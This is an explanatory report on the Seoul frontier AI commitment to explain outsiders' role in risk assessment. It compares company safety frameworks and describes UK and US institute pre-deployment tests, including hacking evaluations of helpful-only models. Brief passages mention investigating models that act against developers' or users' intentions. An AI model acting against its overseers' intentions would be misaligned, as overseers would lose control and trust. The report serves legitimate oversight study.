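# The Seoul pledge on outside involvement in frontier AI risk assessment

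## What did the companies promise in Seoul about outsiders?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary promises by companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, a two-day international meeting on the safety of advanced AI. The summit was the second in a series, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and before Paris in February 2025. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a separate declaration in Seoul, as the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. The Seoul commitments place no duties on governments and carry no penalties.

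Sixteen organisations initially agreed to the pledge, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine are based in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). On 7 February 2025 the UK government added four more companies: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that day.

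Every signatory promised to publish a "safety framework" by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The four companies that joined late did so three days before that deadline. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

The promise about outsiders is in Paragraph VIII of the commitments, which requires each company to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging its models, its safety framework and its compliance with that framework. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Under the first (Paragraphs I to V), companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Under the second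 (Paragraph VI), they are accountable for developing and deploying those models safely. The third (Paragraphs VII and VIII) concerns transparency towards people and bodies outside the company.

### Frameworks, tests and testers

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR dates the first to September 2023. Companies give them different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The UK government was also pressing companies to publish such policies in 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

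A framework centres on its thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company acts on it. One of Google's early thresholds, for example, was a model being able to help an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks. Under Paragraphs II to IV, a signatory promises to set such thresholds, describe the safeguards that will keep risks below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

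Developers run evaluations to find out how close a model is to a threshold. These are structured tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might give the model increasingly difficult hacking tasks and record where it fails. Red-teaming is more adversarial. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's briefing, defines it as testing with techniques intended to exploit any deficiencies in a system. The two overlap but can serve different purposes. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not count outside red-teaming as outside evaluation, because evaluation requires experts in drawing out what a model can do. On that view, a company could have many outside red-teamers without having any outside evaluation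 of its model's capabilities.

Developers report their tests, results and safeguards in a system card (or model card), a document that they publish with a model.

Two government bodies test models from outside. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI below). The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute a day before the British one. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US institute's task was to turn an existing federal framework for managing AI risk into concrete evaluation and mitigation steps. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Third-party assessors are non-government organisations, such as METR, that test models or review a developer's safety work. Any of these testers has pre-deployment access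 if it can use a model before the public can.

### Two earlier promises

Seven companies had already promised outside testing before Seoul. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight pledges to the White House. The first, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to carry out internal and external red-teaming, with a testing regime that would draw on independent experts for all major public releases within scope. The scope was limited to generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The sixth pledge was to publish reports on significant new models, including their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, which is roughly what a system card contains.

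Eight more companies made the pledges in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had acted but published nothing about it, and only the pledge on public reporting obliged companies to publish. The White House had also created no mechanism to monitor the pledges. Paragraph VIII, which predates the study, addresses part of this problem because it commits companies to explaining outsiders' involvement.

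The second predecessor is the understanding reached at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments there recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, explained in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that only the developers had tested new models until then, and that the world should not rely on them to "mark their own homework".

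The companies' promises at Bletchley are harder to establish. *Safety Testing*, a chair's statement, lists the companies in the room and describes a shared recognition that collaboration on testing matters, but it does not commit any named company to providing a named institute with a model. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament went further and welcomed commitments from companies to work with the new institute on pre-deployment testing. CSIS reported that seven companies had committed themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, from May 2024, put the number at four. It cited a Politico report from late April, a few weeks before the companies agreed to Paragraph VIII, that three of the four had not yet given the institute the access they had agreed to.

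### Paragraph VIII, phrase by phrase

The one-sentence paragraph commits companies to "explain", but specifies no audience or deadline. Publication is only implied by the preamble, which has companies demonstrate their compliance by publishing a safety framework. That makes the framework the natural place for the explanation and the Paris summit the natural deadline. A system card would also work, and would suit facts that change from one model to the next.

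The company has to explain the role of "external actors, such as governments, civil society, academics, and the public". The words "such as" leave the list open to other external parties, such as commercial testing firms. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also counts customers and other AI companies among external stakeholders. METR, as a non-profit, fits under civil society. "Governments" means any government, whereas several other clauses refer only to a company's home government, defined in the commitments as that of the country where it has its headquarters. The broader wording matters for UK AISI because none of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, although Google's DeepMind division does.

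These actors may be "involved in the process of assessing", which is the loosest phrase in the sentence. It covers both a professor who spends an afternoon commenting on a draft and an institute that tests a model for a month. The wording sets no minimum for access, time, independence or freedom to publish, and an outsider can be involved in an assessment without influencing the decision that follows from it.

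The sentence then lists three things to assess. The first is the risks of the company's models and systems. The commitments cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has nothing to explain. The other two are the adequacy of the company's safety framework, meaning whether it is good enough, and the company's adherence to it. If a framework calls for a test of biological-weapons knowledge every six months, someone reviewing adequacy would ask whether six months is too long given the speed of development. Someone reviewing adherence would ask whether the company ran the tests on schedule, and would need records that outsiders don't normally see.

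The grid has twelve cells, one for each pairing of four kinds of actor with three objects of assessment. Only the headings come from the Seoul text. The examples in the cells are invented to show what each kind of involvement could look like.

| External actor | Risks of the models | Adequacy of the safety framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | A state institute tests a model's hacking skills before release | Officials comment on draft thresholds | An institute inspects records to see whether the promised tests took place |
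| Civil society | A non-profit assessor measures what a model can do without supervision | A campaign group reviews which risks the framework leaves out | A non-profit reviewer compares the company's decisions with its policy |
| Academics | University biologists red-team a model | Risk researchers examine whether the thresholds are low enough | Scholars examine one release decision against the framework |
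| The public | Users report dangerous behaviour through a bounty scheme | The company consults the public on a draft | A citizens' panel hears evidence on whether the company kept to its policy |

The four kinds of outside actor in the pledge are only examples, so a company could perhaps leave out the public without contradicting the wording. The three things to be assessed are a closed list, with an "and" before the last: the risks of the models, the adequacy of the safety framework, and the company's adherence to it. A company that describes its outside model testing at length but doesn't say who reviews its framework or its adherence has covered only one of the three.

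### What "if at all" permits

Suppose that Larkmoor, an invented developer, publishes a safety framework whose only line on outsiders is "No external actors are involved." That line covers every kind of outsider and all three objects of assessment. Under Paragraph VIII, companies only have to explain how, if at all, external actors take part, so Larkmoor has met its wording without involving any.

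A rival would breach the pledge if it gave a government institute a month with each new model and paid a university to review its thresholds, but never mentioned either arrangement. A company that writes only "we work with a range of outside experts" asserts that outsiders are involved without explaining how, so on a strict reading it complies less well than Larkmoor does with its blunt statement.

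*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* made the same point early on, that the companies had committed to explaining whether they involve outsiders, not to involving them. Its quick survey of public information found that no company was explicitly giving this explanation, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had only gestured towards involving outsiders. Computer Weekly's summary made the promise sound firmer by leaving out "if at all" and saying that the signatories had committed to explaining how external actors "are involved".

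Even this modest duty has some value, because customers, journalists and legislators can use a published "none", and a company would find it awkward to write. In the UK government's Seoul press release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) suggests, when discussing Paragraphs I and VII, that before training a model a company could name the outside bodies it has contracted to test it, the resources they will have, and the number of weeks or months they will get. Anyone could then check after the release whether the company had followed through. A company could include all of this when explaining "how" outsiders are involved under Paragraph VIII. But the duty is useful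 in this way only if companies answer in that much detail and someone compares the answers, and the wording doesn't guarantee either.

### Under transparency, and without an exception for secrets

Paragraph VIII falls under the outcome on transparency, while accountability has its own outcome. Accountability usually means more than publishing information. A company has to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, pass judgement and bring about consequences. Sunak told the press that the Seoul commitments would ensure both "transparency and accountability". But the accountability outcome contains only Paragraph VI, which gives no role to anyone outside the company. Under it, companies adhere to Paragraphs I to V, keep their internal governance under review, and assign roles and resources.

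Paragraph VIII is stricter than Paragraph VII in one respect, though, because it has no exception to disclosure. Under Paragraph VII, companies are to be publicly transparent about how they carry out Paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. Belfield stresses that a company must therefore weigh a fact's sensitivity against the value of publishing it and cannot simply declare it confidential. The exception applies to Paragraphs I to VI, so on the plain wording of Paragraph VIII, a signatory cannot cite trade secrets as a reason to leave out how outsiders are involved.

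Two things weaken this. In the heading of the outcome, companies promise only to be "appropriately transparent", and a company could use the word "appropriately" to justify disclosing less. The results of outside evaluations also fall under Paragraph I, where the exception does apply. A signatory might therefore have to tell readers which institute tested its model and how, but could withhold the findings without breaking the pledge.

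### The clauses with more in them

Larkmoor's one line would satisfy Paragraph VIII, but it would also show that the company had not kept the commitment in the preamble. There the signatories affirm that they will implement current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats, without the qualifier "as appropriate". A company that involves no outsiders in assessing its models cannot be doing external red-teaming. The preamble is still less exacting than the White House pledge, because it drops the reference to independent experts and the promise to cover all major releases.

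Under Paragraph I, risk assessments "should" also consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent third-party evaluators or home governments. This goes further than a commitment to explain, because a company that has an outside result should take it into account. But the paragraph does not oblige the company to let anyone produce one.

Under Paragraph II, companies should define the thresholds in their frameworks with input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate. Thresholds are only one part of a framework, however, and the company decides whom it trusts. Under Paragraph VII, companies should share details they cannot publish with trusted actors, again including home governments. A government can use these details to form a judgement, but the paragraph gives it no right to demand more and does not oblige the company to respond.

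These clauses support outside assessment of model risks, though unevenly. The public also has a role in it, because the preamble pledges to encourage third parties to find and report vulnerabilities. There is less support for outside judgement of whether a framework is adequate, and it comes mainly from Paragraph II. No clause gives comparable support to outside assessment of whether a company follows its framework. The information that companies publish or share under Paragraph VII may help someone check, but the only review in Paragraph VI is the company's review of its own governance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that an independent party should assess whether a company follows its framework, but no signatory undertook in Seoul to allow that. The commitments mention such an assessment only in Paragraph VIII, as something for companies to explain.

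## What did the signatories' safety frameworks say about outsiders?

At least eight of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 included a role for outsiders, but few firmly committed to one. Most of the promises concern model risks, and most depend on a condition that the company judges for itself, such as "where appropriate". In the extracts that METR compares, only Anthropic promises to have an outsider check whether it follows its framework, and only G42 and Magic, a US developer of coding models, promise outside input on whether the framework is good enough.

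The table sorts the promises by the three things Paragraph VIII lists. A promise is firm if the company says it will act, even if only after a stated event, and conditional if the company can decide not to. Most companies write "third parties" or "external experts" without saying which of the paragraph's four kinds of actor they mean, so the actor appears in each cell.

METR's extracts show the frameworks' wording as of December 2025, and any of the companies may have changed it since. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second row, taken from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI maintains alongside its older Preparedness Framework. In all other rows, "no passage" means only that METR's extracts on accountability and policy updates contain no promise to involve an outsider. The full framework may contain one.

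| Framework | Risks of the models | Adequacy of the framework | Adherence to the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Firm: input from external experts; notice to the US government if a model needs stronger safeguards | No passage | Firm: third-party review about once a year |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Conditional: outside feedback on risk reports. Firm: public external review in certain cases | No passage | Firm: third-party review about once a year |
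| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Conditional: third-party tests of capabilities and safeguards; expert opinions | No passage | No passage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Conditional: input from experts, academics, industry bodies and governments | No passage | No passage |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Conditional: information for governments | No passage | No passage |
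| Meta | Conditional: external experts | No passage | No passage |
| Magic | Conditional: external advisers may help with tests | Firm: outside advice before the company raises a threshold | No passage |
| G42 | No passage | Firm: annual external review | No passage |
| Cohere | Firm: support for customers who run their own tests | No passage | No passage |
| xAI | Conditional: contact with law enforcement over an imminent threat | No passage | No passage |
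| Microsoft | No passage | No passage | No passage |
| Amazon | No passage | No passage | No passage |
| Naver | No passage | No passage | No passage |
| NVIDIA | No passage | No passage | No passage |

Most of the twelve cells in the original grid, which has four kinds of actor, are empty. The frameworks name no kind of actor for adequacy or adherence, which account for eight of the cells. G42's annual reviewer, for example, could be a university, a consultancy or a state body. For model risks, four companies name governments, but three of them mainly commit to passing on information. OpenAI names academic researchers. Members of the public can take part through Anthropic's bug bounties, which reward people for finding ways around a model's safeguards, and through user reports, which OpenAI lists among its ways of detecting safety incidents. No company names civil society, although a non-profit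 assessor would fit under "third parties".

### Who decides whether outsiders assess a model

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes three roles for outsiders. They can test a model's capabilities, try to break its safeguards, or give an opinion on the evidence presented to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on whether a launch is safe enough.

Each role for outsiders depends on OpenAI's judgement. The framework provides for outside testing of capabilities only if OpenAI deems that a launch warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". If no suitable assessor is free before the launch date, the company can launch without one and still meet its commitment. The terms for testing safeguards are similar, and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" for an independent opinion.

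Meta's risk assessment involves internal experts and, "where appropriate", external ones. Its example disciplines include engineering, legal and policy, so an external expert could be a lawyer who never uses the model. Magic makes its own engineering team responsible for evaluations, "potentially in collaboration with external advisers". It also commits to designing tests for dangerous capabilities with input from relevant experts, but does not say they will come from outside the company.

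In Cohere's framework, the outsiders are the company's customers. Cohere's chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is ready, but the company undertakes to support customers who want further tests before launching something built on its models. This gives people outside the company a role, but a limited one for the purposes of the Seoul commitments. A hospital, for example, might test whether a model summarises patient notes correctly, which would reveal little about severe risks.

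G42 can rely on outside results without giving outsiders access to its own model. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model, and someone has found that other model to be definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. This saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive tests, but G42's conclusion is only as reliable as the other organisation's evaluation and the benchmarks used to compare the two models.

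The extracts from Microsoft, Amazon, Naver and NVIDIA describe internal oversight instead. Executive officers at Microsoft, senior leaders at Amazon and the board at Naver make or approve the important decisions. NVIDIA describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in development, and interviews with engineers to pick up early warning signs. METR finds accountability in all twelve frameworks, but it counts internal measures like these, so its finding is not evidence of outside scrutiny. Microsoft and Amazon do promise to publish information about their evaluations, which readers can use to form a view, but normally only after the company has made its own assessment.

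### Telling a government is a smaller promise

Three companies made promises about governments, mainly to inform them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to notifying a relevant US government entity if a model required more protection than the ASL-2 standard. ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2) was the lower of the two sets of safeguards Anthropic then used. The promise was firm, but it gave the government no role in checking whether Anthropic had chosen the right level.

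Google DeepMind's version is weaker and would take effect later. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. If a model reaches one and Google DeepMind judges that it poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities, where this would help the development of safe AI. The company could therefore decide that its safeguards were sufficient and not tell any government that a model had reached a critical level, even though a second opinion would be most useful on that decision.

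xAI's wording concerns emergencies. If it learns of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, it "may" notify and cooperate with law enforcement agencies if it decides that this is warranted. It also points out that its employees have whistleblower protections for taking such threats to government agencies. Staff could thus inform a government when the company had not, but only about an imminent threat, and nothing in the passage brings officials into routine assessment.

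OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the exception because it gives governments some input. When deciding which risks to track, OpenAI incorporates feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies "where appropriate". The framework doesn't say what they see before they comment.

### Who judges the framework, and whether the company follows it

G42 promises an "annual external review" to ensure its framework's "adequacy", a word Paragraph VIII also uses. METR's extract doesn't identify the reviewer or say whether G42 will publish the findings. The same sentence refers to benchmarking G42's practices against industry standards, which is a weak test if the whole industry has set its thresholds too high. G42 also promises to engage with government agencies and academic institutions to help shape industry standards, but its governance board, which consists of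 four company officers, oversees its own compliance.

Magic's framework calls for outside input when the company raises a threshold or changes the benchmarks it uses. It may raise a threshold if public evidence suggests that more capable models are safe. Either change requires approval from its board, "with input from external security and AI safety advisers". Magic therefore gets outside advice when it wants to relax its own rules and has the most to gain from doing so, but this provides no check on a threshold that was too high from the start.

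Other companies review their frameworks themselves. In its yearly update, Google DeepMind assesses whether its framework is appropriate and whether the company has adhered to it. These assessments cover the last two items in Paragraph VIII, but the results go to corporate governance bodies. OpenAI assesses its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least every twelve months, considering factors its legal department finds relevant. Microsoft discusses possible improvements every six months, and Amazon revisits its framework at least once a year.

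When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it left its commitment to outside compliance reviews almost unchanged. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could establish that Anthropic published a risk report on time without asking whether the report's conclusions were right.

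Such a check can still catch lapses. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that its own 2024 review found that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An outside reviewer with the same records could have found the missed deadline just as easily. But Anthropic commissions the reviewer, and the clause sets no test of independence and doesn't commit the company to publishing the result.

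### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced a section on external review. Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July. The current policy has a much more detailed procedure for outside review than version 2.2 did, but Anthropic has weakened one earlier promise and dropped another.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to seek expert input. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, it said it would seek input from external experts while developing and conducting its capability and safeguard assessments. It now says it will "usually" seek feedback from trusted outside parties on its Risk Reports. It promises to publish these reports every three to six months, assessing the risks of all its public models and some internal ones. The outside input also comes later in the process. An expert who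 helps design a test can change what the company measures, whereas someone commenting on a draft report mostly has to work with existing results. Anthropic still allows for outside evaluations "as appropriate".

Anthropic's policy no longer mentions giving notice to the US government. The nearest current promise is to share policy recommendations with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying routes to new chemical or biological weapons. This doesn't require Anthropic to tell officials when a particular model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, so it may still have to notify governments by law.

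The main addition is public external review of Risk Reports. Anthropic describes it as an experiment and says that it will "work toward" making it a regular practice. It must complete a review only when a report meets two conditions together:

- **The report covers a "highly capable" model.** One way to qualify is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research.
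- **The public version is "significantly redacted".** This means that Anthropic has removed so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this description.

The Trust, a body of trustees within Anthropic's own governance structure, can request a review in other cases. It gained this power in April 2026, along with the right to approve the reviewers. This makes the decision to hold a review less dependent on management, although the review the Trust requests can be public or private.

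When a review is due, the reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors can have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company, and a team can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. At least one reviewer must see each section of the report, with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights. Reviewers assess the reasoning, state their disagreements and comment on whether the public redactions are justified. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

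An outside review would usually come too late to stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and decide on any resulting deployment plans before the report goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that submission and have 30 days to comment. Because Risk Reports follow a calendar rather than individual launches, some of the models they cover may already have been public for months. A critical review could still influence later decisions or embarrass the company over a past one. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's and may require this later.

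The rewrite therefore replaced a modest promise that applied to every assessment with a much larger one that Anthropic may rarely have to keep.

### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. A short section, "Input from external experts", covers the same three roles as the *Preparedness Framework*: independent evaluation, tests of safeguards and opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. The wording is weaker, since OpenAI "may" seek input from third parties, whereas under the *Preparedness Framework* it "will" work with them once its conditions hold. The newer framework also adds possible contributors, including academics and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The two frameworks apply together, so the weaker wording doesn't cancel the earlier promise.

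In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had concluded that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards.

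OpenAI then set out more specific plans for outsiders in a post on its website. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported on 22 September that the company had published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles, one of which gives it time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas:

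- safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given stage, during training, internal use and public release;
- critical safeguards during internal use and after release;
- capabilities in OpenAI's risk categories, such as biology and cybersecurity;
- investigations of critical incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

Private companies and non-profits would do this work, in assessments that could last weeks or months. This goes considerably further than an offer to test models "when available and feasible", because it extends from training to the period after release. All four areas still concern the risks of models and how OpenAI controls them. An incident investigation might reveal that the company had broken its own rules, but none of the areas is a general review of whether OpenAI follows those rules or whether the framework's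 thresholds are in the right place. The principles also require access to be proportionate and subject to legal, security and intellectual-property limits, so many of the terms would still have to be negotiated.

By November, OpenAI had named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI says only that these decisions "may" go to two internal bodies for oversight, the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

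### Why the promises cluster around model risks

This is partly because the Seoul text supports outside testing of models more strongly than outside checks on adherence. A company working through the commitments one by one would have had more reason to write about outside testers than about outside auditors.

Testing is also easier to arrange. An assessor can learn a lot about a model by using it, while someone checking adherence needs internal records, and someone judging adequacy needs an agreed standard for what is good enough. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the kind of review it proposes, and OpenAI's references to availability suggest it expected a similar shortage. A shortage of assessors and procedures is a fair reason for caution in early frameworks, but it doesn't explain phrases such as "where appropriate" or "may", which let a company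 decline even when a qualified assessor is available.

California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes alongside the company policies, has since reinforced this pattern. It requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI's section on external experts covers the same two tasks. But the bill became law in September 2025, so it cannot explain the frameworks companies published for the Paris summit seven months earlier.

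### Does any framework answer Paragraph VIII?

Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions Seoul. None of METR's extracts from the other ten companies' documents cites Paragraph VIII, though the full documents might. A company could still satisfy the paragraph without citing it if it covered all three things to be assessed.

Anthropic comes closest. It explains who can review a Risk Report, what they will see, how long they have and what they can publish, and it separately promises a review of whether it follows its policy. But it doesn't say whether any outsider judges if the policy itself is adequate. External reviewers recommend ways to reduce the risks in a report, which could expose a weakness in the policy, but assessing the policy isn't part of their task. Changes to the policy need board approval after consultation with the Trust.

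OpenAI's section on external experts looks most like a direct answer, since it has its own heading and distinguishes several kinds of input. But it lists only possibilities. OpenAI may consult an independent evaluator, but the section doesn't specify whether it normally does or what would lead it to. G42 addresses adequacy in one sentence and, in METR's extracts, does not mention outsiders in the other two parts. Meta, Magic, Google DeepMind and xAI mention outsiders while describing something else, such as who attends a risk discussion or whom the company might call in an emergency. Cohere's passage is as much about customer service as about safety.

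The extracts for Microsoft, Amazon, Naver and NVIDIA contain no account of outside involvement and no plain statement, like the invented Larkmoor's, that there was none. Silence is less informative than such a statement, because a company that says nothing may have no outside assessors or may have several and describe them only in its system cards.

### The signatories without a framework

Eight signatories are missing from the table. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of the six was among the twelve companies with frameworks in METR's comparison of December 2025. Neither source would show a framework published after that date. It is quite possible that some of the six have published one since then, because an older copy of METR's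 list also had NVIDIA among the companies without a framework.

METR's list of signatories without published frameworks includes all three Chinese signatories and the only French one, Mistral AI. Two of the six on the list, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed late, but so did Magic and NVIDIA, which have published frameworks. The other four signed in May 2024 and had almost nine months to prepare, so joining late doesn't explain the missing frameworks. Nationality doesn't fully explain them either, since the United Arab Emirates has one signatory with a framework, G42, and one without, the Technology Innovation Institute.

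METR treats IBM and Samsung separately because each has published something else in place of a frontier safety framework. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices but has not produced a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance instead of in a data centre. Models that small are unlikely to count as frontier models, so even a detailed account of outside testing in Samsung's document would probably not show how the company involves outsiders in assessing frontier AI risks.

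All eight companies missed the Paris deadline for publishing a framework. They could still use a system card to explain how outsiders were involved, but only in assessing their models' risks. Without a framework, outsiders have no set of rules to judge for adequacy or to check the company against.

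## What have the UK and US government institutes tested before release?

The two institutes have mainly tested how much new models could help someone cause serious harm, especially by hacking. They have also tested biology, software development and safeguards, and UK AISI has more recently examined whether models act against their users' intentions. These tests all fall under the first item in Paragraph VIII, the risks of the models. In 2024 the institutes published detailed joint reports, but by late 2026 only UK AISI was still regularly publishing its assessments of individual models.

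### From agreement to published result

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement. The US institute, then called US AISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, more than three months before the Seoul summit. It later announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In April 2024, the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

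The company then supplies a version of the model that may differ from the public one. The version of OpenAI's o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the final safeguards and had trouble using software tools. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers can't see how much help it could give, so a developer may deliberately supply a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training. The developer may also switch off its classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, but this leaves the model's own refusals in place.

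The testers get a limited period with the model. The US AISI and UK AISI technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes how they used it. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment, ran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote their report. With o1, some faults remained after the first full run, so staff made more fixes and ran everything again. A short testing period can therefore make the results less accurate and limit how much the testers cover.

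Many of the tests run the model as an agent, which takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The institute's software sends the model a task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command in an isolated virtual environment, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model solves the task or runs out of steps.

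In both joint exercises, the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before release and published a report afterwards. The developer still decided whether to release the model, and the institutes stated that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

### The two joint tests of 2024

The UK and US institutes' first joint exercise tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Staff used written questions, agent tasks, probing by scientific experts and red-teaming. They compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

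OpenAI's o1 followed in December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it in the same areas except safeguards, and added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. The table gives the main hacking scores for both models and the software scores for Sonnet. The last column shows the best comparison model on each test.

| Model and test | Institute | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
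| Sonnet: 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Sonnet: hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Sonnet: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human improvement | US | 57% | 48% |
| Sonnet: software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| Sonnet: general reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |
| o1: 40 public hacking challenges, at least one success in ten attempts | US | 45% | 35% |
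| o1: the same challenges, average over single attempts | US | 35% | 30% |
| o1: hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| o1: hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 46% | 46% |

Neither model was clearly better at hacking than its predecessors. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public challenges, against 14 for the best comparison model, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. Sonnet did better on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks. UK AISI used 47 challenges and had developed 32 of them privately, which reduces the chance that a model had seen the answers in training.

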